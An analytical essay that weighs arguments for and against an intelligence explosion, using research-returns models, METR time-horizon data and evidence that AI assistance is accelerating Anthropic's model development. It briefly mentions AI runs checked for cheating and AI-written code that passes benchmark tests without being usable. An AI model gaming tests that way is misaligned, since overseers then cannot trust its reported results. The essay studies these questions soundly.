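The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. During steady growth, if research effort grows at a rate g_S, the technology grows at g = λ · g_S / (1 − φ) = r · g_S, so r is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, that is 0.35 / 0.068, or about 5. For the US economy, r is about 0.3 based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates.

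Moore's law is the standard example of research becoming less productive, yet its returns are far above the threshold for a runaway. Research productivity fell 18-fold while density grew about 3 millionfold, and machines whose research capacity had grown 3 millionfold could have made up for that fall many times over. With p = 1.8 and a starting growth rate of 35%, the formula gives infinite density after 3.6 years. Yudkowsky makes the same point informally, noting that Intel's chips improved at a faster exponential rate than its research spending.

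We can also use the equation to test Yudkowsky's claim that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers had made less than exponential progress. The claim is wrong as stated, because the number of engineers was growing exponentially, and that alone can produce exponential progress. A corrected claim, that such a curve would wrongly imply progress slower than the growth in research effort, holds for chips. If r had been below 1, density would have grown more slowly than research effort, which grew 6.8% a year, but density grew 35% a year. The corrected claim fails for the whole economy, where output grew more slowly than research effort.

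All of this assumes that S = m · A, which means that doubling transistor density would have to double research of every kind, including running experiments and building factories. Thorstad cites an argument about bottlenecks by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. If the link is weaker and research effort grows only as A^s, growth accelerates when s · r is above 1. For chips, s would need to be above about 0.2, so each doubling of density would have to raise research effort by only about 14%. With the economy's r of 0.3, each doubling of technology would have to raise research effort roughly tenfold.

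Bottlenecks differ greatly between fields. Yudkowsky notes that astronomers and particle physicists already book every minute on their instruments, so faster thinking would mostly leave them waiting for instrument time. Mathematicians need little except time to think. Most laboratories shut at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that brains limit them more than equipment does. That seems right for laboratories staffed by people, but if thinking became much faster, equipment would soon limit many of them.

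Yudkowsky compares such delays to those in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If all of them had been released immediately, with the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, research that has to wait for new factories could drive its own growth and still proceed at a manageable speed. Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid the wait by improving its software instead.

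### Computing is not intelligence

So far the technology has been chips, and the output has been more transistors. Concluding that intelligence drives its own growth requires a further step, because a model trained with ten times the computing power is not ten times as intelligent in any obvious sense.

Scaling laws describe how a model's average error, or loss, falls as training compute rises. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss of language models was proportional to compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^20). This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and later formulas add a minimum error that no model can avoid, but they also show diminishing returns. Thorstad uses this pattern as evidence that growing inputs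 will not bring proportional gains in intelligence.

A small fall in loss can still come with a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all the words in a text. Most words are either easy to predict or freely chosen by the writer, and only a few depend on getting a calculation or an inference right. Suppose a model's loss averages 1 bit per word, and one word in fifty is the answer to a problem. If the probability the model gives the right answer rises from 1/32 to 1/2, its loss on that word falls from 5 bits to 1 bit. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by 4/50 of a bit, or 8%, while the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding half the time. In practice, a fall in loss may come from better predictions of any part of the text, including punctuation, so we can't tell from its size how much ability has improved.

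In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten reaches a sceptical conclusion using a different kind of measure, the error rate on tasks such as recognising faces. He grants that the benefits of fewer errors will probably be somewhat larger than his model predicts, but he thinks the model is still far from establishing an intelligence explosion. This seems fair, though failing to establish an explosion is not evidence against one.

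The gap between computing and intelligence also matters less than it may seem, because someone with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if no copy is any cleverer. In Yudkowsky's description, Hanson expects an economy of software copies of human minds, in which new computers quickly become new skilled workers. If copies partly duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, but the effort S still grows in proportion to the hardware. Diminishing returns on the intelligence of a single mind would therefore rule out a runaway only if the extra copies were nearly useless too. However, copying cannot start the process until an AI can do most of the research job.

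### Would a better machine design a better one?

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the feedback argument its best-known modern form in 2010. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, as Thorstad reports it, is that a designer's skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion to its own intelligence. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers would then design one 10% more intelligent than itself. After n generations, intelligence would grow by a factor of 1.1^n, which passes 1,000 at the 73rd generation.

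The thesis gives a number of generations but no date. If each generation took a year, the thousandfold gain would take 73 years and the growth would be an ordinary exponential. An explosion requires the generations to get shorter as well. Small departures from the thesis also change the result greatly. If each percentage gain were 5% smaller than the one before, so that 10% was followed by 9.5% and then about 9%, the total gain would never exceed about sevenfold.

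Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average human. He considered Turing's advantage in design ability relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Both replies are convincing. The thesis has to hold for dozens of generations in a row, and a comparison between two people is very little evidence of that.

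Felten assumes much weaker feedback in a second post for Princeton CITP, where a machine's skill at designing other machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so that dI/dt is proportional to log I. Intelligence at time T then grows like T · log T. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000 it would rise about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. His evidence is the linear rise of chess ratings. Felten accepts that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but as a student of computational complexity he finds the similarity very plausible. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

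Chess is fairly weak evidence for this. Linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth on Felten's own ExpElo scale, and it isn't clear which scale better reflects skill at designing machines. Chess also has a ceiling that machine design may not have. Felten's third post for Princeton CITP cites research that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3,600, only 100 or 200 points above the best programs of 2018. Computing power was also never the only input that mattered. Yudkowsky points out that Deep Rybka 3 was rated 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while using about a fifth as many operations per second.

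The AI researcher François Chollet went further in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that science makes only linear progress even when its resources grow exponentially. Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the remaining discoveries that would give them the most total impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

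The numbers don't fit the exponential decline that Chollet saw in them. An exponential decline shrinks by the same factor at every step, so a fall from 801 to 310 should have left the third researcher with about 120. The numbers fit much better if total impact grows with the square root of total effort, which would give the second researcher 332 points and the third 255. Under this rule, exponentially growing resources would bring exponential progress at half the rate of resource growth, rather than linear progress, until the pool of discoveries began to run out.

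The simulation nevertheless supports Chollet's main conclusion about self-improving machines. If knowledge grows with the square root of effort, doubling the effort gives half a doubling of knowledge, so r = 1/2, which is below the threshold. An AI that did all its own research in such a field would progress in a straight line and then slow down. Chollet's separate formula for a self-improving AI is less informative because it assumes that each discovery is worth a constant fraction less than the last, so the total value of all discoveries is finite and progress has to stop. As with Huebner's bell curve, the limit follows from the choice of formula. Chollet had no data for the model and asked readers to treat it as "something you've read on a random blog". He also acknowledged that early growth could look exponential if there were enough big discoveries to make.

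### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad offers the most complete case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, and that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth. He also argues that intelligence has grown far more slowly than the computing power behind it. Like Garfinkel, he points to drug research, where the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He attributes this decline to the nature of the problems, so he thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not prevent it.

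Ideas may be getting harder to find, but that is compatible with an explosion, as the chip figures show, if research effort grows fast enough to offset the difficulty. The same point affects Thorstad's criticism of Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 model has machine intelligence approaching infinity after 18 months. In Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement is the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. He supposes that intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly as in Moore's law, and infers that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the system then provides the effort itself, dI/dt is proportional to I².

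Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, since it rose 18-fold. Bostrom did mistake outside-driven growth for feedback here, but correcting the mistake changes less than Thorstad suggests. The effort needed for each *doubling* rose, and Thorstad concludes from this that recalcitrance rose. But the effort needed for each added transistor, which is closer to Bostrom's definition, fell by a factor of more than 150,000. With φ = 0.8, the exponent in Bostrom's equation drops from 2 to 1.8, and the model still reaches infinity. Thorstad's more serious objection is that a doubling of transistors is not a doubling of intelligence, so Bostrom has no evidence about how recalcitrance changes for intelligence.

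Physical limits determine where growth stops, but growth could still accelerate before reaching them. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Yudkowsky replies in effect that minds have a lot of room to improve, because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light and each operation gives off about a million times more heat than the physical minimum.

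Yudkowsky also looks to evolution for evidence against steeply diminishing returns. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits this comparison is heavily simplified. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the gain in ability did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. Brains also grew instead of shrinking as they became more efficient, which suggests that extra brain tissue was still worth the energy it used. This history suggests that intelligence could improve a good deal without exponentially growing effort. But natural selection made those improvements, so they don't directly show how good minds are at improving minds.

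Some defenders make a more modest claim that doesn't require a blow-up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written with the philosopher Will MacAskill, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. A century of progress in four years would be 25 times the normal pace, and progress could then slow again. In the comments under Princeton CITP's first post, Christiano wrote that if economic growth rose from today's rates to something like 10% or 100% a year, most people would call it a singularity. Thorstad's objections to sustained growth over many orders of magnitude are much weaker against a short burst.

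### What would count as evidence

The equations suggest that one sign of self-driven growth would be faster progress than the inputs explain. If a technology has an r of 5 and research effort grows by 6.8% a year, it should improve by about 35% a year. If it began to improve by 50% a year while staff, spending and computing for experiments kept to their old trends, the difference would need another explanation. That could be AI, but it could also be a lucky discovery or spending that companies had not disclosed.

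Doubling times that shorten as AI does more of the work would be stronger evidence. In the feedback equation the growth rate is c · I^(p−1), so when p is above 1, growth speeds up as the level rises. The timing matters because a rush of investment could also shorten doubling times. The evidence would be more convincing if the fastest gains came in the kinds of research that AI had taken over most fully. But growth could be self-driven even if doubling times didn't shorten. If machines did all of the research and r were below 1, their progress would be entirely self-driven and would steadily slow.

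The most direct evidence would be a measured speed-up of research, from comparing similar projects with and without AI. A single measurement isn't enough, because feedback requires the speed-up to grow as AI improves. AI that made a laboratory 50% faster, and never more than that, would lift the pace of progress only once. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares a one-off improvement to someone with a $100,000 salary who buys one $10,000 bond and spends the interest. Their income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there. It grows exponentially only if they keep reinvesting the interest. For AI to sustain exponential growth without any increase in human effort, each doubling of the technology would have to multiply research effort by 2^(1/r), which is a factor of 1.15 if r is 5 and 2 if r is 1.

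The measurement also has to cover all of research, not just the tasks AI does well. If AI does half the work ten times as fast and people do the other half at their old speed, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

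## Have AI capabilities themselves grown exponentially?

The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. This is the best evidence that AI's capabilities, and not only the money and computing behind them, have grown exponentially. But it comes mostly from tidy tasks whose answers a computer can check. Another measure of the same progress rises in a straight line. Success rates are also much lower than the benchmarks would suggest on the messier work that AI companies give their own systems.

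### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, not two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get usable timings for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's value for those instead.

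An AI model then makes six attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

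ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how much each doubling of length lowers the odds. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its 50% time horizon is then 2^7, or 128 minutes. If we instead require an 80% chance of success, the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, and the same model's horizon falls to 2^((4.2 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 26 minutes.

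The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, not how long it works. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon may consistently complete some two-hour tasks and fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

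### From seven months to under four

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about 14 times in seven years, or once every 5.8 months on average. Later estimates show that most of the speed-up came in the second half of the period.

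| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. Some of the faster growth came from the change in tasks rather than from the models. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the two sets probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty. But growth had also sped up on the old set, where the doubling time was 196 days over the whole record and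 109 days since 2024.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

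A curve whose doubling time has halved is not strictly a single exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but the revised record fits a single exponential slightly less well. It looks more like Nordhaus's series for the cost of computing, which appears on a logarithmic chart as successive straight segments with different slopes. The latest figures don't show that the doubling time is still shrinking, since the new estimate of 3.6 months is longer than the 2.9 months METR found in January for the period since 2024.

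METR's measurements are least reliable for the most capable models. In January, 31 of its tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. foxphilip had made a similar point in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* when the longest horizon was 12 hours, writing that "we've just lost our yardstick". The longer tasks in the November update help, but they rely on estimates of how long people would need. A time horizon of a working week is therefore a much rougher measurement than the two minutes or two hours of earlier models.

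Errors in the human times matter less for the growth rate than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts, guessed times and the small number of timed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because multiplying every task's length by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

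An error that grew with task length would change the slope of METR's trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated.

### An S-curve with a low ceiling

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenges the exponential trend most directly. It fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. METR had reported that the inflection point of such a curve lay far in the future. The paper found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025, and concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

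A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling of this one. On the older set of METR tasks that Ge and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. The curve must therefore have passed through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

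Models passed that ceiling almost immediately. In December 2025, METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older tasks, though with a very wide margin of error. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Opus 4.6's 12 hours are about 3.6 times the ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra's working week is about 12 times the ceiling. The switch to new tasks explains little of the gap. It raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but a ceiling 55% higher would still be only about five hours.

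Ge and colleagues also reported that their S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. This comparison favours whichever curve best fits the latest models, because it measures errors in minutes rather than percentages. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the older tasks, so a curve that doubles that figure adds only 29 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so a curve that is wrong by just 10%, or 17 minutes, adds about 300, ten times as much.

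METR fitted its exponential to the *logarithm* of the horizon. On that scale, the twofold miss counts about 50 times as much as the 10% miss. Logarithms seem the better choice because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its size. METR's interval for GPT-4 spans about eight minutes, while its interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max spans more than five hours. Fitting a curve in minutes treats both estimates as equally precise, so the curve will follow the noise in the largest values. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the curves were optimised for different measures of error. They also acknowledge that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

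METR's reason for rejecting a logistic curve is also sound. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in them can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. Here, adding one more model to the data would have changed the result a great deal.

### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues offer a second model that is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning added to it:

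h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Suppose base models have almost stopped improving while γ₂ · r rises from 1 to 9. The horizon still grows fivefold, from 2 to 10 in units of γ₁ · b, so its growth can look exponential even after one of the two S-curves has levelled off.

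In the fitted curves, the inflection point for base models falls in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. Ge and colleagues consider both this forecast and continued exponential growth plausible.

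The idea resembles Kurzweil's successive S-curves, but Kurzweil expected a new curve to arrive every time. Ge and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees the next one, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart cannot show whether it will come.

In the November update, task lengths were still doubling every few months, with no sign of the predicted plateau. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the two forecasts had diverged just four months earlier. The model is also hard to refute, because if growth continues, its supporters can say another breakthrough must have occurred. To test it properly, someone would have to define in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

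### What a doubling is worth

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This finding is about what the horizon measures, not how fast it has grown. Their statistical model doesn't use AI models' release dates, so they call the exponential growth "entirely empirical".

This flat stretch does not seem to have created the recent acceleration, although GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and its successors had to cross the easy part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996.

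METR's formula draws a straight line through the flat stretch instead of following it. Its published horizons for models in that range are somewhat wrong as measures of human time, but they track ability very closely. The acceleration therefore also appears in the ability scores, and the flat stretch did not cause it.

The time horizon could be a less reliable measure of ability for longer tasks. METR's data in this analysis covered tasks of up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way beyond that. If a month-long task were hardly more difficult for AI than a week-long one, the horizon could quadruple with little gain in ability. If it were far more difficult, the horizon could stall while models continued to improve.

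The method also depends on whether the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI. It does for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the link was weak for questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study in which Mertens and colleagues found a weak link across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

### Other yardsticks

A single benchmark is of little use for measuring long trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can distinguish between models only while their scores are well away from 0% and 100%, and models pass through that range quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore links many benchmarks using models tested on several of them.

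The index has risen roughly in a straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability, including the index, and found that several clearly accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. It warns that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

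The index and the time horizon agree well once we convert one into the other. At 5 index points per doubling of the horizon, the recent rise of 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. METR's January 2026 revision gave the same figure for the period since 2023. At 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, the horizon would double every ten months.

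Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the problem of scale leaves us unable to say whether AI is improving exponentially. This argument is right about the shape of the curve, but it is less damaging to the claim that progress has accelerated. The speed-up around 2024 appears whether progress is measured on the index or in hours, so the choice of scale is unlikely to explain it.

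Progress would look different again if measured by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested this measure in November 2026, when they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Perplexity equals 2^L, where L is the model's average loss in bits per word. A model with a loss of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

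Lower perplexity is better, but even a perfect model could not go below the level set by how unpredictable people's writing is. Progress is slow. Under the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, a fivefold yearly rise in compute would cut the loss by about 8% a year, so halving the loss would take almost nine years. After one year, the model with a perplexity of 8 would reach 6.8, while its time horizon might have grown tenfold.

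Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, questioned the proposal in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limits on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. This training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The objection seems strong because reasoning models, which rely on such training, account for much of the recent acceleration.

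| Yardstick | Unit | Shape of recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Minutes of expert work | Exponential, doubling about every four months |
| Logarithm of the time horizon | Number of doublings | Straight line |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Points with an arbitrary zero | Straight line, steeper since 2024 |
| Score on one benchmark | Percentage correct | S-curve that ends at 100% |
| Perplexity | Equally likely next words | Slow fall towards a floor |

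Of these measures, the time horizon is the best candidate for showing exponential growth, because hours have a natural zero and employers pay for them. But this holds only if an hour of METR's tasks resembles an hour of people's actual work.

### The gap with real work

METR warns that its tasks differ from most jobs. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that no program can check. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace, although some executives have changed their companies' strategies because of it.

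METR's first paper on time horizons contained evidence of a gap. It rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. METR's paper tested models from early 2025 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the objection to basing the headline result on the tidier tasks still applies.

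AI's work can also pass an automatic test without being useful. METR asked open-source maintainers to review code that AI had written for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, often because the code was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The best recent evidence comes from inside the laboratories. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company examined how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents finished without human help:

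| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading. Naam estimated time horizons at 80% reliability from models' scores on the Epoch index and compared them with the same models' performance inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam's estimate from the index was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal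 figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also argues that the gap is widening.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but that people remained involved.

To check the size of the gap with METR's formula, we place each of OpenAI's two bands at the geometric mean of its limits, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw a success curve through them. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's numbers.

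These estimates are rough, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported on. Still, they suggest that the choice of reliability level explains much of the disagreement. Within seven months, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks, at a pace not far behind METR's trend, but not much more reliable on short ones. The 50% horizon matters more to someone who can check the agent's work and try again, while someone who has to trust the result needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

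### Replies to the comparison

One of the objections Naam answers is that some of the tasks researchers give an agent may be impossible for any agent, for example because it lacks access to a system or because the instructions leave out something essential. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at no more than 80%, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Its 50% horizon would fall much less. METR removes such tasks when it finds them, so part of the gap could come from the researchers' requests rather than the agents' abilities, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

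Another possibility is that the Epoch index is a poor basis for estimating time horizons. Naam's figures for recent models are converted from index scores, not measured by METR, so an error in the conversion would affect every ratio. But such an error could hardly explain a factor of 33 on its own. A third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, internal data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models can do, but this wouldn't explain why the same models do so much better on benchmarks than at work.

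The hours may not be comparable either. METR's experts come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, while OpenAI's estimates describe human effort inside a company whose staff know its code well. A job that takes such a person two hours might take a newcomer a day, so an hour of work at OpenAI may represent a harder task than an hour on METR's scale. This would make the gap in ability smaller than the gap in hours.

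Internal horizons could also be much shorter than benchmark horizons and still grow exponentially. If they were always 33 times shorter, they would have the same doubling time and would lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore matters more than the gap's size. OpenAI's figures seem to support that claim at 80% reliability but much less clearly at 50%, and two dates seven months apart are too few to establish a growth curve.

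### Tasks that call for judgment

A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, suggests that the most important question about a month-long task is whether the answer can be checked automatically. If it can, developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on millions of attempts. This kind of training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

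METR's November update tested some tasks of the second kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

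The models did get better at designing tests, though. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while it rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The researchers still found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be lower than a test METR would want to use.

This is real progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time for it, because the ratings rank the designs without measuring how much better one is than another. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. So far, exponential growth has been recorded on work that a computer can score, which is only part of the work that AI research depends on.

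## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at one leading company. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that help from AI caused most of the change. The estimate is the most direct evidence so far that growth in AI is partly self-driven, but it covers only one company and about a year of faster progress, and most of the data behind it isn't public.

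### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team did not test the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

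The main published measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The index's zero point is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the comparison of slopes.

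The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The estimated speedup also depends on the date chosen for the start of the faster growth. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the jump in scores that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, finds that growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times, if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5. If the break is placed at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rises to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times, mostly because of one two-month jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential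 RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that METR's data on unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

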